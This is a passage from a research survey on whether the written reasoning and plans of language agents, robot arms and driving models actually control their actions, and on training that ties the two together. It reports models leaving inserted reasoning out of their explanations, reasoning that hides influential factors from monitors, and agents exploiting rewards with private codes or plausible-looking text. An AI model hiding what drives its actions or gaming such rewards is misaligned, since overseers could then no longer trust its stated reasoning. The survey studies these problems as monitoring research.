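A settled preference means that the agent would make the same choice if the reasoning continued as it actually did. A new sentence can still change that preference, as the appended claims did. The model may therefore still have been using the late reasoning, which may have had no effect because nothing in it challenged the choice.

The tool decisions studied by Esakkiraja and colleagues are harder to fit into this account. The model's choice was sometimes present before any reasoning, and when researchers reversed the choice, the reasoning changed to match. Evidently, reasoning and choice can each influence the other. Transplanting text shows that an action can follow the written reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from. If an internal preference had already shaped the text, the text would carry that preference to the action, and the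 transplant would give the same result.

Even when written reasoning controls an agent's action, the agent's later explanation can be inaccurate. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, for example that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because it hated humans. The insertions changed the models' answers, but when asked to explain the change, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning in over 90% of cases with such extreme thoughts.

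### When the task needs the reasoning

The results so far suggest that reasoning reveals most about an action when the agent couldn't have chosen the action without it. In the file system, reasoning made a large difference to performance, and Qwen3-8B's commands followed it closely. In poker, asking for reasoning made less difference, raising agreement with the reference action from 53.1% to 61.0% for Haiku and from 55.9% to 56.9% for Flash-Lite. Haiku's decisions also departed from its stated rule more often. But these studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

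Lanham and colleagues had found a similar pattern within a single study. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often as the models grew or the sums became easier. Larger models and easier sums both make written reasoning less necessary.

An agent can also depend on reasoning that it doesn't need. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised the large model's accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting the reasoning short changed its answers more often than on any other task except algebra. Similarly, some of the tool-using agents described earlier adopted false search results for questions they could answer alone. A gain in average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the text affects a particular answer.

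The condition has a more serious problem, which is that necessary reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on diagnoses of thyroid disease. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. They then removed one fact at a time and sampled the reasoning many times. With p₁ for the chance of a correct answer when the fact is present and p₀ for the chance when it is absent, the share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

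(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model was right 50% of the time with the patient's sex included and 40% without it, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The measured minimum was 19% for sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", but the reasoning almost never used either fact openly.

The model might have needed the reasoning for another part of the diagnosis and added the effect of sex at the last moment. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact only once the answer had settled. Inserting sex this late produced about 7% of its full effect, and inserting the thyroxine entry produced about 14%. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. The fact may have slightly influenced many steps that were about something else.

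Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to become visible in the written reasoning when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on that factor. They conclude that it isn't enough for the answer to need the reasoning, but they did not test this stricter condition, which is still a hypothesis. The lock task may come close to meeting it, since an agent has to work through a file's history before it can tell whether the file is locked. Someone watching that agent would have a good chance of seeing why it moved a file. In contrast, a patient's sex can change a diagnosis without the model having to write a sentence about it.

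The condition may also apply to fewer tasks as models improve. In the lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi found that reasoning reduced violations at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reduction was smallest for the largest model (11.5 percentage points, compared with 15.7–26.4 for the others), because larger models broke fewer locks even without reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more of it internally. Claude Opus 4.5's gain from filler is a small example of this. Bürger and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion parameters, and none of the lock, grid or poker studies used a leading model. A stronger agent may therefore not need written reasoning for tasks that required it in these experiments.

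The tasks were also simpler than most real work. The grid had one fixed layout, and the file agent's full history stayed in its prompt, whereas software for longer jobs often summarises or drops old messages. When Mouseli and Moayedi extended the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning began to matter, cutting violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. A real job can also combine a step that needs written reasoning with one that doesn't. An agent might need to write out a long calculation to find the cheapest supplier, then choose a different one because of a preference it never needed to write down. Running the whole job without written reasoning would show that the agent needs it, but perhaps only for the calculation. To find out whether the preference also depends on written reasoning, a researcher would have to keep the finished calculation in the prompt and test the choice of supplier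 separately.

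## Stated plans and actual movements in robots and driving models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot or a car. Many of these models write a short plan first, for example that the car should stop because the light is red. They then compute the movement from the images, the instruction and the plan. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a new plan for every batch of ten small movements. The driving model Alpamayo writes a single sentence, and a separate component uses the sentence and the images to generate the car's path.

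A car's path can be measured directly as a direction and a length in metres, so only the stated plan needs interpreting. In the poker study, a program had to find the agent's decision in its prose, and the program's mistakes looked like contradictions by the agent. Measuring movement also reveals partial effects. An edited plan might shift the path by half a metre, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same.

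Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) point out in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that one written step can cover many batches of movements. A robot that plans to pick up a cup may spend several batches just reaching for it, so the plan can be faithful even if the next movement doesn't resemble the plan.

### Editing the plans of four driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the plans of AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. They kept the images fixed and measured the average distance between the paths the model produced before and after each edit. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also reworded each plan without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this paraphrase:

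effect of edit = path change after edit − path change after paraphrase

To put the effects on a common scale, they blanked each model's camera images and measured how far its path moved. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that movement. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.

| Edit to the plan | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
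| Replaced with filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

Deleting the plan affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its content did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of content, by up to 19.46%, but deleting its plan had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. A researcher who only deleted the plan would have concluded that Alpamayo-1.5's text didn't matter, even though a wrong plan could change the car's movements.

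Manalu and colleagues take these results as evidence of weak coupling between plans and movements, but blanking the camera images gives only a rough basis for comparison. A model without images may produce an erratic path, so the 19.46% figure can't be read as the plan's share of control over the car. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.09 metres at its end, which could matter beside a parked truck. The effect also depends on how much the new plan differs from the old one, since changing "keep speed" to "stop" should move the path more than changing it to "speed up a little". The measure is also only a distance, so it doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new plan described.

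### Agreement without control

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited plans that committed the car to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its plan in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" plans were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA in the first dataset and 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5.

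The model that responded most consistently to changed content therefore agreed with its own plans no better than chance, while AutoVLA agreed with its plans but responded less to changes in them. A correlation between words and movement doesn't show that changing the words would change the movement. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and if that instruction names the turn, both the plan and the path can follow it without the plan influencing the path. Similarly, Agent C matched the oracle's answers because it could already see the goal.

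Road curvature could distort this direction check because Alpamayo's plans often concern small adjustments, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. Suppose the car follows such a plan exactly and moves one metre to the right within its lane, but the road bends gently to the left. On a curve with a radius of 600 metres, following the road for 60 metres shifts the car about 60² / (2 × 600) = 3 metres to the left of its original heading. The path would end about 2 metres to the left overall, and the check would count a contradiction. If bends are unrelated to nudges, the check could find agreement only about half the time, even for a faithful model. AutoVLA's 7-metre separation suggests that its plans more often concerned real turns, which a gentle bend would not hide.

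Curvature should not completely erase the difference between left and right plans, because left and right bends would tend to cancel out over many scenes. But with only 155 scenes and endpoints spread over several metres, chance could hide a true difference of a metre or so. A fairer check would compare two paths in the same scene, one after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right", so both contain the same bend. The rewriting test already produced some such pairs, but Manalu and colleagues report the distance between the paths, not which one lay further left.

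### Erasing the object named in the plan

If a plan cites a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images should change the plan. Manalu and colleagues erased cited objects from the camera images for AutoVLA and both versions of Alpamayo, in 425 combinations of model and object. They used a tool that also removes shadows and reflections, rejected images in which traces of the object remained, and had each model generate a new plan and path.

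None of the new plans cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the plans depend on the images and aren't just common driving phrases. But the new path didn't always match the new plan. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's plan changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed nearly the same. Curvature can't explain this mismatch, because the road was the same both times. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred, so the example shows only that they happen.

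If erasing the pedestrian changes both the plan and the path, that does not prove the plan controls the path either. The images are an input to both, so the path could have responded to them directly.

### Braking for obstacles that exist only in the text

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between agreement and control for speed instead of direction. They tested ORION and both versions of Alpamayo in CARLA, a driving simulator, and grouped the results by scene type and distance to the obstacle. Across these groups, ORION's change of speed was compatible with its plan 74–100% of the time. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 13% when it was 10–20 metres from a car blocking its lane.

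Timing caused much of the disagreement between Alpamayo's stated plans and its movements. The car braked early and was already moving slowly while its plans still called for slowing down. A reader would count these cases as mismatches, even if earlier plans had caused the car to slow down.

To test whether a model's written plan controls its driving, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text into the models while they drove on an empty road. Reinserting each model's own plan changed nothing, so the procedure itself was not responsible for any effect. In ORION, the inserted text affected the car, but not through its ordinary meaning. Inserting a plan from a moment when the car had braked, at every step, shortened the predicted path at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres), and repeating the single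 word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.846 metres). A plan to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted plans. When the plan mentioned a car ahead that wasn't there, the model travelled 20.1 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. When the plan mentioned a pedestrian who wasn't there, it travelled 14.9 metres less. On another empty road, the model's own plans mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four trials. When given a plan to accelerate, it finished the route in all four.

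Nguyen and colleagues then placed real obstacles on the road and inserted a plan stating that the road was clear. Without this plan, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text could override the images when the obstacle was less prominent, but four trials per condition are too few to determine how prominent an obstacle must be for the car to stop despite the plan.

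Alpamayo was trained on real-world footage, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it and it may have relied on text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard these effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used the kind of real footage the model was built for, which may be one reason they call its coupling weak. But the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. At a single step, the imaginary car shortened the path over the next two seconds by only 0.39 metres. The 20 metres built up because the false plan was inserted repeatedly, and each bit of braking changed the car's position at the next step.

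### Correcting a driving model's plans

If plans control movement, better plans should improve driving. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network called TRUST to estimate, while a plan is being written, whether it will be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST raises the probability of words that are more likely to lead to a correct plan. TRUST doesn't change the driving model's weights, so any change in the driving must come through the plan's text.

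In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green, although the car was in a lane with a yellow left-turn arrow. When the researchers gave it a plan to stop for the arrow, the car slowed down. The best of six sampled paths then averaged 2.02 metres from the recorded human drive, down from 8.83 metres.

TRUST raised the share of plans that a language model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%, in a test of 730 plans. Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 driving clips in a simulator and looked separately at the 300 in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. In these hard clips, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, a relative drop of 30.4%.

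That is a fall from 46 clips to 32. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which could easily be chance. They must therefore have risen from 98 to 104 in the easier clips. The drop in the hard clips may also overstate the correction's benefit, because those clips were selected for the uncorrected car's poor results. Some of those runs were probably just unlucky and might have gone better on a repeat without the correction. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a simpler method that picked the best of four complete plans left the collision rate in the same clips unchanged. Over the full set, the corrected car also stayed 5.9% closer to the recorded route.

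The braking results suggest that the plans had some control over the car. In the hard clips, TRUST increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, a factor of 2.2. The total loss of speed after such statements rose by a factor of 2.9. If the extra statements had no connection to the driving, we would expect the car to lose little or no speed after them.

### One robot arm, two results

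Karnik and colleagues tried the same correction on the DeepThinkVLA robot arm. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper held something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 simulated episodes. The text evidently affected the arm's actions, because the correction changed the outcome of 145 episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

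The researchers also compared plans to grasp or release with the movement of the robot's fingers during the next ten steps. The fingers moved as planned 9.0% of the time, the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and by no more than 2 millimetres the rest of the time. Little or no movement is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the arm may still have been moving towards the object or already holding it. Movement the opposite way is stronger evidence. After plans to release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

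In a further test of 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues replaced the plans altogether. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own plans, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect of plans on the same model. They used ten tasks set in one scene, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. Since every task starts from the same objects, the images can't show which one the user wants. They replaced object names in the instruction or the plan, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box":

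| Instruction | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the plan. The correct plan raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Success was still 38 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5–15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted.

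The two studies' results differ partly because the robot did not always need the plan to learn its goal. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot could get the goal from that. In the last row of the table, the plan was the only source of the right goal. The type of edit also matters. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier tests, replacing object names did more damage than shuffling the sentences or inserting random words. The arm may use the plan mainly to identify its target and largely ignore claims about its grip.

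The two studies' results still partly conflict. With a correct instruction, replacing the object names in the plan lowered the success rate of Trinh and colleagues' robot by 20.8 points, while a similar edit by Karnik and colleagues caused no measurable loss. In an earlier run across four groups of tasks, Trinh and colleagues had found losses of 19.3 points where only language gives the goal, and 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points in the other three groups. The average loss is about 8 points, but 5 is the most that Karnik and colleagues' margin of error would allow if their 100 episodes were spread evenly over such groups. The edits also differed in detail, and Trinh and colleagues' method duplicated the markers around each altered plan, which had an unknown effect on success.

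Five recorded episodes of the stove task suggest that the effect of such edits also depends on whether the object named in the altered plan is in the scene. When the plan named something that wasn't there, such as a basket or milk, the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the two episodes where the plan named the cream cheese, which was there, the robot went for the cream cheese.

### Separate routes for words and movements

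In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) looked inside G0.5, a model for a two-armed robot, to find out how its plans could differ from its movements. G0.5 seems a good candidate for close agreement between the two because a single network writes the plan, then a token that selects an arm, then tokens that encode the arm's movement.

G0.5's network carries information forward from earlier text in two ways. Six of its 24 layers use attention, which keeps a record for each earlier token and draws on the most relevant records when the network writes a new one. The other 18 use recurrent memory, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it after every token, so these layers can't go back to a particular word.

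Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the network's internal activity is making more likely. They exchanged the parts of this activity that corresponded to "left" and "right". This flipped the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one (88%). They then looked at the 35 cases in which the robot would normally reach with the arm named in the instruction, and counted how often it reached with the other arm instead:

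| What the researchers changed | Reaches redirected, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| The hand named in the instruction | 10 |
| The internal activity for "left" and "right" | 0 |
| The plan's words, forced to the other side | 2 |
| The plan's words and the arm token, both forced | 3 |
| Both forced, plus attention memory from the other instruction | 6 |
| Both forced, plus recurrent memory from a neutral instruction | 10–12 |
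| Both forced, plus recurrent memory from the other instruction | 21 |

The edit that flipped 88% of the plans redirected no reaches, but it stopped 11 of them. Random edits of the same size stopped between 0 and 5, so the verbal activity had some effect on movement. Swapping in the recurrent memory from the other instruction redirected 60% of reaches, but only when the words and the arm token were also forced. Memory from a neutral instruction redirected about a third, so part of the effect may come from removing the old side from memory rather than supplying the new one.

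Palnitkar and Kurdydyk ran the model with each instruction and copied the output of selected layers from one run into the other to trace the two routes. Copying all attention layers reproduced 84% of the change in the plan's side word and 37% of the change in the movement tokens. Copying all recurrent layers reproduced 47% and 100% of the same changes, respectively. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the layers affect one another. Recurrent layers outnumber attention layers three to one, but in a separate set of recordings, six randomly chosen recurrent layers still affected the movement tokens much more than the arm token.

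These results come from one model, and the "reaches" are movements decoded from its output, which no robot carried out. The number of cases is also small, and even naming the other hand in the instruction redirected only 10 of the 35. Still, the results show that words and movements can take largely different routes through a single network, so a monitor that read the words forming inside G0.5 could predict the wrong arm.

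### Driving plans as a by-product

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, propose that in current driving models the written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the path. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, and trained several versions of a model with different inputs removed. On a scale where 100 is best, the versions scored as follows on paths over the next three seconds:

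| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, driving data and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images and driving data, no reasoning | 92.58 |
| Driving data only | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning, no driving data | 54.56 |

The driving data consisted of the car's current speed and motion, its recent path and its route. The version given only this data drove without images or reasoning and scored as well as any other. It could apparently do this by continuing the car's recent motion, which is usually a good guess for the next three seconds.

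Training a model without reasoning shows that reasoning is unnecessary for a good score, but a model trained with reasoning might still use it. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing the decision in a fixed model's reasoning with a conflicting one from another scene, and the score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. Manalu and colleagues, who raise the same objection to training without reasoning, write that Song and colleagues did not edit the reasoning of a fixed model, but the published study includes this test.

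This supports the hypothesis but leaves two gaps. First, the researchers changed only the final decision and left the preceding analysis, which may still have pointed to the original manoeuvre. For the same reason, changing a few statements in the file-lock experiment had almost no effect, although replacing the whole text had a large effect. Second, the driving researchers edited only the model that had all the driving data. The version without that data needed its reasoning more, so making the same edit to it would show whether the reasoning is a by-product in general or only when the car's recent motion reveals the answer.

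Another test shows that the planned path followed the car's recent movement instead. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of that movement, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right, and the planned path reversed too. In every sample they inspected from one model, the reasoning still supported the original direction, which matched the images.

### Why the results differ

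How much a plan controls a model's actions must depend partly on the task, because it varies even when the architecture and training stay the same. DeepThinkVLA lost 19.3 points from a corrupted plan where only language gave the goal, but 3.2 where the scene made the action obvious. Alpamayo-1.5 followed a false plan into a pedestrian near the kerb, but not into a car that filled its lane. A plan seems to have more control when it supplies information that the model can't easily get from the images, the instruction or its recent motion.

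Training probably matters as well. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changed plans than Alpamayo-R1, and in Nguyen and colleagues' single-step tests, the effects on R1 were three to five times weaker. Both research groups point to the additional reinforcement learning that version 1.5 received. Manalu and colleagues write that this is the only difference between the models, but Nguyen and colleagues write that version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data.

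Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. DeepThinkVLA's developers used it to try to strengthen the link between plan and action, but the model's grip often contradicted its plans. Song and colleagues used it to reward their driving model for accurate paths and the right format, and the model still relied on the driving data. Rewarding good driving doesn't train a model to use its plan if it can drive well without one.

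A model's architecture determines how text can affect its movements. ORION compresses its text into a single planning signal, which may explain why a nonsense string can slow the car as much as a sentence. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied two robot models that write no plans, blocking each model's direct access to its instruction while it produced movements. OpenVLA then failed every task, while π0.5 did as well as before on three of four groups of tasks. π0.5 may still have used the instruction by combining it with the images before it began to move.

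G0.5 shows that using one network for both words and movements does not guarantee that the movements follow the words. When Palnitkar and Kurdydyk forced a plan on G0.5, its arm followed the plan in 2 of 35 cases. The architecture may not be the cause, because a language model with the same layers and no robot training usually did follow forced plans. This model wrote a plan to move a marker left or right, then a row of digits for the marker's positions. When they forced the plan to name the wrong side, the digits followed the plan in 192 of 200 cases.

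That contrast could come from the robot training or from the difference between moving a marker and moving an arm. G0.5 can no longer do the marker task, so the researchers could not compare the two models directly. They suggest training the language model on an action task in G0.5's format. Repeating the forced-plan test at intervals during that training would show whether and when the model's movements stop following its plans.

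## Training and design that tie talk to action, or loosen it

Robot training may have weakened the link between G0.5's words and its movements, so a different kind of training might strengthen such a link. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for questions or plans that match their actions. They have also designed agents in which an answer influences the action through a fixed route.

### A reward for questions that predict actions

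Murphy and colleagues considered the most direct remedy for their gridworld agent, which asked mostly about the green goal and sometimes seemed to ignore the replies. They wanted training to increase the mutual information between the agent's question q and its next action a:

I(a; q) = H(a) − H(a | q)

H(a) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the question, and H(a | q) is the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. The paper's expanded version of this formula has its signs reversed, so maximising it as printed would make questions and actions unrelated.

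The difficulty lies in the first term, which depends on how the agent would have acted after every question it might have asked:

p(a) = Σ p(a | q) · p(q)

The program estimates this sum by drawing N questions at each step, getting the oracle's answer to each, and running the action policy N times. Murphy and colleagues added this estimate to an early version of the agent but removed it because the sampling took too long.

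An agent can satisfy the method with a private code, a flaw that a faster computer would not have fixed. For example, when turning left and turning right are equally good, the agent could turn left after asking "red door is closed" and right after asking "green goal is south", whatever the reply. If it asked each question half the time, it would score the full 1 bit, like the version of Agent B that announced its move as a question.

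An agent that properly uses the replies it gets can score zero, as Agent A did, even if its questions vary. When the goal is to the left, the agent should go left after the reply to either "goal is left?" or "goal is right?"

A better reward term would hold the question fixed and compare the agent's action probabilities after the answers "true" and "false". This takes two runs of the action policy per step and no extra questions. It could still reward an agent for reacting to useless answers, so its weight would have to be small compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

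### Rewards for questions whose answers help

Newer methods reward a question according to how much its answer helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes CIGAsk, which trains language models to answer queries that may be ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when a table lists one amount for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask the user a question, or answer. In training, GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended meaning.

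After each reply, a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply in the conversation:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The model receives 0.3 times this gain for each question, in addition to a reward for its final answer. A model that never asks questions can't earn this gain, so a second reward term trains it when to ask, using queries labeled as ambiguous or clear. The model receives 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear query. It receives nothing extra for answering a clear query directly.

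The results below are from 1,952 queries about financial tables. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompted to decide for itself | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| 7B, trained by imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| 3B, trained with CIGAsk | 53.9% | 17.9% | 0.673 |
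| 7B, trained with CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The prompted model asked clarifying questions more often when the query was clear than when it was ambiguous, whereas CIGAsk asked more often when it was ambiguous. But only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, about 61% of the queries that the larger CIGAsk model asked about were clear. A question from that model therefore doesn't show that the user's query was ambiguous, though the model may still have been unsure what the query meant.

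Removing the gain term worsened the answers that followed a question, and removing the other term sharply reduced questions about ambiguous queries. The model therefore learned when to ask mainly from the labels, which describe how people read the query rather than what the model was unsure about.

Neither term measures whether the model uses the reply. The gain is the reply's value to the frozen copy, so the trained model would earn it even if it ignored the reply. The reward for a correct answer does encourage it to use the reply. On a set of general-knowledge questions, 79% of them ambiguous, the larger model gave exactly the right answer 51.1% of the time after CIGAsk training and 10.9% after imitation alone. This suggests that it used the replies, unless the simulated user gave away the answers. Changing the year in a reply and checking whether the final answer changes would test this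 directly.

InfoPO rewards an agent when a reply changes the probabilities of its own next actions, which comes closer to rewarding the agent for acting on what it hears. But this measure changes as the agent trains, a problem CIGAsk avoids by using a frozen copy of the agent.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, gave the job of asking to a separate model. Their setting is simulated customer service, where an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings with software tools. After each tool call, a small model called the clarifier reads the result and decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

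R = (1/L) · [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

where the goal is a written description of what the user wants, and L is its length in tokens. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is zero. Deng and colleagues found that clarifiers exploit this reward when the simulated user is too helpful, because a vague question then brings out the whole goal. Their simulated user therefore revealed details only in reply to a specific question.

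They trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, averaging three runs:

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Clarifications per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

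The gains over having no clarifier are small, about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks per run. Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7% in a wider test with five agents. The drop in clarifications is more convincing. The untrained clarifier asked more than three times as often as the trained one and brought no improvement. Training on ratings produced questions that a judge liked and that helped at least as much in retail, but success in the unfamiliar airline tasks fell well below the level with no clarifier.

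This reward counts any information about the user's goal, even if it would not change what the agent does. In the candy-blending task described earlier, a clarifier could earn reward by asking about the price of glucose syrup, even though the answer would not change the best recipe. The clarifier's questions also reflect its own uncertainty, not that of the separate model that takes the actions. If the clarifier asks which order the user means, the user cannot tell whether the model that will cancel the order was unsure.

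### Consistency as a reward for driving plans

Foutter and colleagues applied a similar idea to the plans of driving models. They first asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning along with its driving. An annotator compared the reasoning Alpamayo wrote before and after such training in 200 scenes. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the reasoning had also improved. But it also improved in scenes where neither version's reasoning matched the road scene, and in some where the earlier version's reasoning was better, so better driving was poor evidence of better reasoning.

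For their own experiments they used a planner that writes three things before it outputs a path: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the next manoeuvre (z₂), and a decision chosen from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping" (z₃). They define a faithful planner as one in which each step depends only on the step before it. With o for the images and a for the path, this means

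π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", such a planner must turn right, even if the images favour going straight. This is the strict standard mentioned in the discussion of causal mediation. Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train on interventions of this kind, so they reward something easier to check, which is whether the steps agree with one another. Let R(u, v) be 1 if step v is consistent with step u, and 0 if not. The consistency of a whole trace is

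F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

The last factor compares the path with the justification directly, in case the decision is too vague to reveal a contradiction.

They prove that a faithful planner always has F = 1 if the judge of consistency makes no mistakes. In outline, each step in a faithful planner comes from the step before it, so a perfect judge will find every neighbouring pair consistent. The path depends on the justification only through the decision, so whatever the path expresses can be traced back to the justification, and the judge will find those two consistent as well. The reverse does not hold, because a planner could compute its path directly from the images, write an explanation that fits, and also have F = 1.

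No useful driving model could meet the strict definition, though. The decision "turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is, so the component that draws the path needs images of the road. A workable standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but let the images guide how the car carries it out.

No perfect judge exists, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first labelled the five pairs in 40,000 traces, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority view of four people 87–95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a smaller model, learned to predict these labels with an average accuracy of 87% across consistent and inconsistent cases. The planner's reward combined the accuracy of its path with the logarithm of Pinocchio's estimate for each pair.

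The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path. Gemini judged the consistency.

| What the added training rewarded | Path error | Consistent overall | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
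| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning that predicts the path | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning that matters when swapped | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as faithfulness gains of 4% over training to match an expert's reasoning and 18% over training only for accurate paths. Both figures are percentage-point differences in consistency. The planner trained with Pinocchio had a path error 3.7% higher than the one trained only for accurate paths. Its descriptions also fitted the images less often than those of the planner trained to match an expert (69.2% versus 76.9%), perhaps because Pinocchio was less accurate on pairs of images and descriptions.

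They also had Gemini paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 of the German scenes. To succeed, a planner had to respond to the hazard in both its reasoning and its path, for matching reasons. The Pinocchio planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, hence the claim that Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive to rare scenes. But those rates represent only five scenes and three, so the difference could easily be chance.

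### Faithfulness or its appearance

A planner can get a reward from the Pinocchio critic either by steering as its text describes or by writing text that fits the path it was going to take anyway. The critic receives only the images, the text and the path. These may be identical in the two cases, so it has to reward both equally.

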